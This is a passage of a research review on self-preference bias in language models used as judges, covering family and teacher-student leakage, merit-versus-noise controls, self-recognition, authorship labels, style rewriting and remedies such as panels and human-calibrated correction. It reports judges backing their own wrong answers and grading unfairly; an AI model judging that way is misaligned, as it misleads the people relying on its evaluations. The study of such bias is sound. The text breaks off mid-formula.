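A text's perplexity varies between models. Two models with similar training should find much of the same text predictable, and so share a taste for it. Where their training differs, each should favor its own text and that of closely related models. The perplexity account therefore predicts some self-preference and some shared taste, with the balance depending on how similar the models are.

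### Summaries unlike a person's

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, instead measured how far model summaries were from human writing. They had models summarize 562 articles in about 100 words each and scored how many words and short phrases each summary shared with the human-written one. Nine small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), then compared the human and model summaries in both orders, making over 94,000 judgments in total.

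The judges rarely chose the human summary, however much wording it shared with the model's. All but the smallest chose the model's summary most often when the two shared the least wording. As the overlap grew, they increasingly chose by position, picking whichever summary came first or last. Even when the summaries came from a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, a Gemma judge with 12 billion and a Mistral judge with 7 billion showed similar preferences for them.

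The link with overlap is weak evidence for a shared taste, because any preference, whether for quality or for style, has to fade as two texts become more alike. The researchers also collected no human ratings, so they can't rule out that the summaries with the least overlap were also better. The result for summaries written by the 1-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence, because so small a model is less likely to have regularly written better summaries than the human authors.

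### Relatives and students

If taste depends on training, a judge should favor the work of related models over that of unrelated ones. Awuni and colleagues found this preference in all four open-weight families they tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). It ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Like Ansari and colleagues, the researchers measured family preference by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both families therefore had the same preference, 7.6 points. Comparing how each judge treated its own family's answers with how it treated everyone else's gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, but that comparison mostly reflected quality,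 because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest.

Adjusting for two human annotators' verdicts left the family preference about as large as before. However, the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they could have missed some difference in quality.

Predictability explained more of the family effect. The judges' average probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from their own family and about 4 for the rest. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They warn that the 61% can't be read as the share caused by predictability, because something else might both make a related model's answers more predictable and lead the judge to favor them. Still, the result is what one would expect if judges favor familiar text. Żatuchin found no such preference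 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one pair of related models is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that a teacher may favor its own student when it acts as a judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers.

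To measure the leakage between two teachers, the researchers calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded the average of its win rates with both teachers. For the smaller type of student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. At that score, two equally good students would each win about 62% of comparisons judged by their own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The score fell as the link between the judge and the writer of the training answers weakened.

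| Link between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer, same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can survive another round of training. A student of the judge wrote the answers used to train a new student, and the judge favored the new student nearly as much. This may partly explain why models from different developers have similar tastes, if they have learned from one another's text, but the experiment does not show how often that happens in practice.

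The three teachers did not share the taste equally. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was −0.1% for one type of student and 1.7% for the other, so neither teacher clearly favored its own students. The large scores all came from pairs that included Gemini. A writer who guessed the wrong judge would therefore have lost little if the choice was between GPT-4o and Llama, but more if it included Gemini.

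The judges did not need to recognize their students' answers to favor them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did differ in detectable ways, since a small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The judges seem to have been responding in large part to style. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

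### Do people like the same text?

A shared taste for model-written text would be less worrying if such text were clearer and people valued it for the same reason. There is some evidence that they do for scientific prose. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had 20 language researchers compare passages from published papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, the average rating favored the polished version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for how exciting it was to read. There was no clear difference in trustworthiness. The preference was modest, and many of the prompts had asked GPT-3.5 for this kind of improvement. But experts wrote the originals for publication, so bad amateur writing can't explain the preference. The five participants interviewed afterwards generally disliked model-written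 prose, even though the ratings as a whole favored it.

In *AI-AI Bias*, people chose model-written text more than half the time for both papers and films, as the models did. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the models. For films, the figures were 58% and 70%. In both cases, people's margin above an even split was about two fifths of the models' margin.

A judge can exceed the human rate without having a different taste, so the remaining three fifths may not be bias, though Laurito and colleagues in effect treat it as such. Suppose GPT-4's abstract is usually a little clearer than the author's. People who read quickly might notice the difference only sometimes and choose GPT-4's abstract 61% of the time. A judge that also preferred clarity but noticed the difference more reliably would choose it more often. The choice rates alone can't show whether the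 gaps for papers and films come from a taste that only models have or from people being less consistent.

This explanation fails for the products, where the models' preference was not an exaggerated version of people's. People chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, so a more reliable judge with their taste would have chosen them even less often, but the models chose them 89% of the time. The difference doesn't show that people were right, since both descriptions were of the same product and people were presumably reacting to the writing too.

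Some AI judges also seem to favor markdown formatting and AI-written fiction more than people do. Of the five judges Soumik tested on markdown, only GPT-4o liked it about as much as the human annotators did. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge favored AI-written stories where human raters did not. A seller whose listing human shoppers prefer could thus lose the sale when an AI assistant does the shopping, and an assistant from another developer might make the same choice.

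## The view that most apparent favoritism is merit or noise

Both views described so far hold that judges give some text more credit than it deserves. Skeptics offer two other explanations. A strong model's answers may win because they are right (merit). A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may approve its own mistake as readily as anyone else's (noise). Researchers can test both explanations on questions with an answer key, which spares them from relying on opinions about which answer is better.

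### Deserved votes

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders. The tasks were math problems, multiple-choice questions from the factual-knowledge test MMLU, and short programming problems checked by running the code. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three tasks.

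Most of those votes were deserved. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own math answers went to the correct one, compared with 95% for a Llama model of similar size. On the other two tasks, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%.

However, a strong model can reach such figures without judging well. If a judge always votes for itself, and its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, then 95% of its votes for itself are deserved, even if the other answer plays no part in its decision. The study also found that models which answer more questions correctly pick the correct answer more often as judges, but the same pattern would appear if every judge always voted for itself.

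Merit can't explain a judge's vote for its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. In such cases, Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on math and 73% on MMLU, though it voted for itself only 55% and 52% of the time overall. Stronger models tended to back their own mistakes more often than weaker ones did, most clearly on these two tasks. But strong models make few mistakes, so nearly all of their votes for themselves can be deserved even if they usually reject the correct answer when they are wrong.

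### Earned and unearned credit

A judge that backs its own wrong answer 86% of the time looks biased. But any question it got wrong is, for that model, a hard question, and it might have backed another model's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to separate the two possibilities. They started from a simple definition:

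bias = self-vote rate − true win rate

The self-vote rate is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer. The true win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer really is better, according to a reference label. The bias can then be split into two parts:

bias = (1 − *w*) × *u* − *w* × (1 − *r*)

Here *w* is the true win rate, *r* is the self-vote rate when the judge's own answer is better, and *u* is the self-vote rate when it is worse. The first product is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The second is unrecognized merit, the votes it withholds from its own answers when they are better. Earned credit, *w* × *r*, is part of both the self-vote rate and the true win rate, so it cancels out.

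Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons. It votes for itself 90% of the time when its answer is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Its earned credit is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so its self-vote rate is 0.70. Its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which equals the unearned credit of 0.16 minus the unrecognized merit of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The overall bias can hide a problem because its two parts offset each other. If this judge had voted for its better answers only 73% of the time, its bias would have been close to zero, but it would still have voted for its worse answers as often as it did. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focused on *u*, the rate at which a judge votes for its own losing answers.

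For each question where the judge's answer lost to a rival's, their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that rival. The judge then compares this replacement with the rival's answer. Neither answer is the judge's own, so any vote for the losing one is an ordinary error.

If the judge in the example picks others' losing answers 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points of its 40% rate for its own losing answers are due to the answers being its own. Across all comparisons, others' answers would also have received 0.144 of the 0.16 in unearned credit, leaving 0.016 as self-preference.

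### What the control removed

The researchers applied the control to re-runs of four earlier studies. They used the tasks from Chen, Wei and colleagues and the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplied three open-ended tasks: following instructions, translating German and answering questions truthfully. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* supplied a reading comprehension test, which Mahbub and Feng had used to see whether rewording an answer reduces self-preference.

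Roytburg and colleagues describe their 89.6% figure differently in different parts of their paper, but their results table shows that it is the share of measured self-preference that disappears. On average, judges backed other models' losing answers about 90% as often as their own. The 89.6% average covers 50 combinations of judge and task, and adding the four from the news summaries raises it to 93.5%. Some judges backed other models' losing answers more often than their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those cases at 100% lowers the average for the 50 combinations to 85%.

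The judge still favored its own losing answers by a statistically significant margin in 28 of the 54 combinations, and the difference was zero or negative in 21. The results below show how much the difference depends on the judge and the task.

| Judge and task | Backed own losing answer | Backed stranger's losing answer | Difference in points | Significant self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
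| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B, math | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | No |
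| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | No |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | No |

(The 54.1% for Qwen2.5 72B on math is lower than the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues found. They counted final verdicts after combining both orders, whereas Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probability of each vote.)

The control also changes which judges look most biased. On code, Qwen2.5 72B backed its own wrong answers less often than most of the other ten judges. But it backed other models' wrong answers even less often, and the 10.3-point gap between the two rates was the largest of the eleven. A judge with a low error rate can therefore still make most of its errors in its own favor.

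Noise should matter less as judges improve, but self-preference grew with size in the Qwen2.5 family. On MMLU, the difference was 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, then 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the one with 72 billion. It also grew on the instruction-following task, from about zero for the three smallest models to 11.9 points for the largest one tested. The estimates for strong models are less certain because there are few mistakes to study, only 20 on math for Qwen2.5 72B.

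GPT-4 showed the clearest self-preference in the original study by Panickssery and colleagues, but here it judged its own losing summaries more harshly than other models'. The other models were newer, however, and included DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their summaries could lose to the same rival and still be better than GPT-4's, which weakens this result as evidence against self-preference.

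### Is the stranger a fair stand-in?

The comparison depends on the stand-in models' losing answers being about as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. Excluding stand-ins from the judge's own model family also made little difference.

A stranger's wrong answer could still differ from the judge's. A judge that believes the answer to a question is B will find an argument for B more convincing than an argument for C, and this would look like self-preference when the judge wrote the argument for B. To rule this out, the researchers kept only strangers that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over math, MMLU and code, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. A shared wrong belief can't explain these differences,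 so they probably come from the reasoning or the wording. Most of the smaller models showed no self-preference in this test.

The researchers also measured the entropy of the judges' votes, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. Judges were about as uncertain about their own losing answers as about others', and the researchers took this as a sign that favoritism was not driving the votes. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favors. If a judge has a 70% chance of voting for its own wrong answer and a 30% chance of voting for another's wrong answer, the entropy is the same in both cases, even though the judge is 40 percentage points more likely to vote for its own.

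If apparent favoritism were only noise, it should shrink when the judge reasons step by step before voting, since reasoning reduces mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, the results were mixed. Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5 14B's on math rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The two versions of the test used different numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough.

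*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this literature and suggests that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, with the cause of the rest still in dispute. That is a fair reading for the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, but all of them are older than the 2026 judges with the largest reported bias. An average reduction of 90% is also weak evidence about any one judge.

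### Answers of equal quality

Another way to rule out merit is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the score-based classification for 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases.

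Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose the same answer both times when judging equal pairs by other models. The difference between the two rates is their measure of bias.

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. The 20 biases average only +1.7 points, so these models have no general tendency to favor themselves. But 17 had a statistically significant bias in one direction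 or the other, too many to explain by random error.

A judge can have a bias score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.1 points, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Its verdict almost always changed when the answers switched places, so its choices depended on position.

The large scores are also hard to interpret. The baseline can't completely remove a judge's general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Whenever a judge is consistent, exactly one of the two answers wins, so the baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge likes. Suppose LongCat writes in a way that appeals to every judge, and the two scoring models give it no credit for this. LongCat would then choose its own answers more often than the baseline, but other judges would also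 choose LongCat's answers more often than the baseline. The positive and negative scores may therefore partly reflect how much each model's answers appeal to judges in general, which may be a matter of merit. Answer Rank Bias, which compares how different judges rank the same answer, avoids this problem.

### Correcting one's own draft

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a model's draft broke one, the researchers found a small edit that fixed the error without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected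 the edit, but in a new conversation and without knowing who had written the draft.

Across 85 drafts by four models, the model that wrote each draft rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and models that hadn't written it rejected 20.4%. If models defended their own work, they should have rejected more edits to their own drafts. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so this test showed no sign of self-preference.

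This result is less firm than it looks because the outsiders varied so much. Authors in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. The outsiders came from different families, and some were probably stricter than others. Authors look more open to correction when they are compared with strict outsiders. Guey and Bougault say they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They used mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few errors of this kind.

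The models that wrote the original texts rejected 39 edits and gave a reason each time. In 38 cases they pointed to a flaw, such as a required name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, the model simply preferred the original. A model's stated reason may not be what led to its decision, but some of these objections seem fair, since the program checked only compliance with the formal instructions and not the poem's quality.

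This test leaves almost no room for stylistic preference, because putting a draft into capital letters doesn't introduce a competing style. The result is therefore equally consistent with judges favoring their own style and with judges having no bias. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that the bias persists even when the criteria are objective enough for a program to check.

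### When the measure of quality is imperfect

Merit can also distort studies that try to correct for it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for human ratings and counted any extra credit that judges still gave their own answers as bias. If GPT-4o's scores reflected a real strength in its answers that the human annotators missed, the extra credit would be deserved but would still count as bias. The researchers acknowledge that variation in human ratings could inflate their estimates. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but on a scale that corrects for chance, their agreement averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got high scores.

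To check this, the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the families being tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own answers. Those answers could still deserve the extra credit, but only if the human annotators and the outside models had both missed the same merit, so merit is a less likely explanation for these two judges.

The effect was small, at about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But it was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could determine which of them scored higher. For both models, it was larger than usual on logical correctness. That would be expected if a model that makes a reasoning mistake also accepts the same reasoning as a judge.

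### More room for style

The main reply to the skeptics is that style matters least in the tasks that are easiest to check. A math answer, for example, is right or wrong however it is written. The re-runs by Roytburg and colleagues can help test this reply because three judges (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) judged both tasks with an answer key and open-ended tasks. Averaging their results gives the following differences between how often they backed their own losing answers and how often they backed other models' losing answers.

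| Task | Source of the reference label | Average self-preference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Answer key | 1.0 |
| MMLU | Answer key | 1.6 |
| Code | Running the program | 2.5 |
| Translation | Three AI models | 4.8 |
| Truthfulness | Three AI models | 11.0 |
| Following instructions | Three AI models | 11.5 |

The same judges showed several times as much self-preference on the open-ended tasks. Part of the increase could be measurement error, since a majority vote of three AI models decided which answer was better. That is less reliable than an answer key, and some of the answers marked as worse may have been better. The judges' answers were also compared with those of different models on different tasks. Still, the pattern is consistent with style driving much of the preference. It also suggests that results from math and code will understate self-preference in grading essays or comparing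 job applications, where there is no answer key.

Noise also doesn't explain the strongest cases among newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own medical answers an average rank of about 1.7 out of eight, whereas random ranking would have averaged 4.5. Errors common to all judges can't explain the preferences that Mikhailov and colleagues found, because they subtracted the average amount by which six control judges exceeded the human labels.

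The control that replaces the judge's own answer with another model's also can't detect a preference models share for model-written text, because both answers come from models. In the re-run of the news summaries, some of the competing summaries were written by people. A judge that preferred model-written prose would favor both its own and another model's summary over a person's, even when GPT-5 had judged the person's better, and the subtraction would remove this preference along with the noise. GPT-4 chose other models' losing summaries 67% of the time on the CNN articles and 70% on the XSUM articles, more often than chance. It may have preferred model-written text, or it may have disagreed with GPT-5 about which summaries were better.

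## What triggers the preference and what reduces it

A judge might favor its own model's work because it recognizes the work, because a label names the author, or because it likes the style. Correlations can't easily separate these explanations, since a model's own text is usually also the text it finds most familiar. Experiments can separate them better by changing one factor while keeping the quality of the work the same.

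### Can models recognize their own text?

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, could recognize their own answers. Each model wrote "security questions" designed to let it identify its own answers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. None could do so consistently, and they tended to pick the best answer instead. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The results were much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

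Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw one text at a time and had to name its author from a list of the ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. For the 500-word texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts. Some of the failure may be reluctance to claim authorship, and a model that won't claim a text might still treat it differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether it had written a text, it almost always answered no, and in one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

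These results seem to conflict with those of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that they recognized their own writing better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one. They also tended to claim the better text as their own. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. This could explain part of GPT-4's success, since the other two models in the Panickssery study were weaker. It doesn't explain all of it, because most models still did somewhat better than chance against models of equal strength.

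A model's internal activity may also reflect who wrote a text even when the model can't report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five models was less uncertain about the next word in its own text than in any other model's. The effect was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at 2 billion. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity clearly separates model-written news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short. Neither result shows that this information affects a judge's verdict. A judge could also respond to familiar text without connecting it to an author.

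St. Amand and colleagues tested the link between self-recognition and preference by training three models to recognize their own text, then having them rank answers to 805 everyday instructions. After the training that most resembled judging, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in most versions of the test. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

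St. Amand and colleagues argue that the last result supports recognition over style as the explanation, because the preference shifted to whichever text the model had learned to claim as its own. However, as with the fine-tuning by Panickssery and colleagues, the model may just have learned to pick that kind of text whatever the question. The effect was also strongest when the training was most like the judging task, as one would expect if the model carried over a habit from training. Recognition training can evidently create a preference, but it is unclear whether judges without that training get theirs in the same way.

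### What a label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* studied labels without having models write any prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every sentence came from the same list, no model could favor its own wording. But the models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

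Without labels, the judges showed almost no preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness. The estimate was 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores, and 0.18 points with them. An analysis that let the effect vary by judge also found no clear average preference, but it found large differences between judges.

This result is some evidence against the idea that a model writes and grades by the same standard. If it did, a model that picked the story elements it considered most useful should have rated its own selections higher. The preference may appear only when models grade prose, or answers that disagree about facts.

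The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised a selection's score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of the selection's actual source. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six of the ten judges both raised the scores of work labeled as their own and lowered the scores of work labeled as another model's. A follow-up used 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised their overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered their feasibility score by 0.12.

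*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used the names of models instead. Popov had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10 under six filenames, one of them "Document_from_Claude.md", and collected 10,944 scores. On average, naming the judge's own family in the filename instead of a rival changed the score by −0.04 points for Sol, −0.10 for Sonnet and +0.05 for Argon. The differences for individual texts were much larger. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, and a book extract 0.56 points lower.

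A second experiment with 90 model-written texts allows a direct comparison of the effects of the text and the label. Under a neutral filename, Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than its strictness and the writer's general quality would predict. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet 0.28 points lower. Labeling those texts as the work of the judge's own family rather than a rival added only 0.02 points for Sol and Sonnet and 0.16 for Argon.

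The text therefore mattered more than the name. However, Popov had to put the filename in the prompt, and the label effects differed in a small check with uploaded files. The larger effect in the story experiment may come from the wording "your own," which directly identifies the work as the judge's without bringing in a company's reputation. This matters most when a model revises a draft and can see that it wrote it.

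### Changing the style

*Beyond the Surface* tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other strong models gave them. Rewriting cut it from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. For Qwen2.5, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points in the 7B model and from 2.0 to 1.2 in the 72B model. These are reductions of 30% to 61%, but the smallest drops in points may be due to chance. With 500 questions, a fall from 2.0 to 1.2 points amounts to four verdicts. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the Llama 3.1 8B result.

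Training two models on the same conversations had a similar effect. Llama 3.1 8B then had a self-preference score of 2.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the version its developer had trained, and Qwen2.5 7B had a score of 1.1, compared with 7.6. This fits the idea that judges' preferences come from training and differ less when their training overlaps.

Mahbub and Feng made a much smaller change, replacing two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each answer came with a short explanation. When the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the edits made four of the judges pick the right answer more often, by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points. The edits probably didn't work by lowering quality, because human annotators saw no difference in quality, and the same edits affected judges much less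 when the answer belonged to another model.

Making the two answers sound even more alike had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both were in its own words, it became more likely both to recognize its own wrong answer and to prefer it. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge picked the one it agreed with. Style still had some effect, since the three larger judges chose the rival's correct option more often when they had written the explanation for it themselves.

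The difference in tasks may help explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Two answers to an everyday request can both be good and differ mainly in presentation, so rewriting them in a common style removes much of what a judge could favor. But rewording can't remove the contradiction between two different answers to a multiple-choice question.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the effect of the synonyms to weaker self-recognition, but their programming results suggest that recognition may not be necessary. Another model restyled the judge's faulty code without changing what it did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared this code with a correct solution by GPT-3.5, it chose correctly 55% of the time, up from 23% before the restyling. It recognized its own code about as often as before (14.3%, compared with 14%). This is weak evidence at best, because there were only about 22 such cases.

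Some of the improvement may not come from reducing self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own losing answers 5.8 to 8.0 points more often than other models' losing answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chose their own less often, whichever model they were compared with. If changing two words makes those two judges more accurate, the reason can't be that it removes a preference for their own work.

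### Comparing the remedies

Hiding labels is free and worth doing, but it doesn't remove the preference for the text itself. Researchers have tested several other remedies, the newest of which is a correction based on human preferences that *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested on five sets of comparisons. The studies measured bias in different ways, so the figures below don't allow a precise ranking of the remedies.

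| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling judges not to guess the author | 1.22-place bias remained | None | No test without the instruction |
| Rewriting both answers in one style | 30% to 61% less self-preference | A rewrite of every answer | Answers that differ in content |
| Replacing two words | Overall accuracy up for six judges, down for three | A small edit to each answer | Judges that were right to prefer their own |
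| Yes-or-no criteria | Less bias than pairwise comparison, about the same as direct scoring | Writing and checking the criteria | Errors the judge can't see |
| A panel from five model families | Less bias, equal or better accuracy | Five times as many judgments | Preferences the panel shares |
| Correction based on human preferences | 46% less family-related error (median) | Many human verdicts | Small datasets and rare groups |

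We can learn little from the first row about the effect of instructions, because Ansari and colleagues gave every judge this instruction. Without it, the bias might have been larger or exactly the same.

The synonym edits can also make a judge less accurate, because a judge is often right to prefer its own answer. DeepSeek-V3 became better at rejecting its own wrong answers, but its overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so it must also have rejected more of its correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain in overall accuracy, at 5.4 points.

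Yes-or-no criteria might be expected to leave less room for favoritism. To measure what remains, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a ratio:

ratio = (rate at which a judge passes its own failing work) / (rate at which it passes unrelated models' failing work)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test, the ratio was 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio could be so high partly because it almost never passed other models' failing code. Errors in GPT-5's own code might also have been harder to spot, but its ratio stayed above 7 in three of four difficulty groups.

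A likely explanation is that a model overlooks the same bugs when checking a program as when writing it, and a clearer criterion won't help with that. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. Judges were especially likely to favor themselves on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that deduct points. Dropping criteria that judges often disagree on reduces the bias, but may also remove some that matter.

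A panel dilutes the bias of any one judge. If only one of eight judges favors an answer, the average moves by an eighth of that judge's bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places would therefore shift its own answers by about 0.37 places in the panel's average. Excluding a model from judging its own answers would remove that shift, but related models would still be on the panel.

Combining judges in a panel doesn't reduce a preference they all share. All five judges in *AI-AI Bias* liked GPT-4's product descriptions far more than people did, so a panel of the five would have differed from the human shoppers as much as its average member did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that the quality of the judges on a panel mattered more than the variety of model families.

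Human preferences can correct a bias that all the judges share. The method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* starts with the judge's confidence that the first of two answers is better. It then compares this confidence with human choices in different groups of cases, such as those with an answer from the judge's own family. The error for a group is

error = | average of (*Y* − *f*) |

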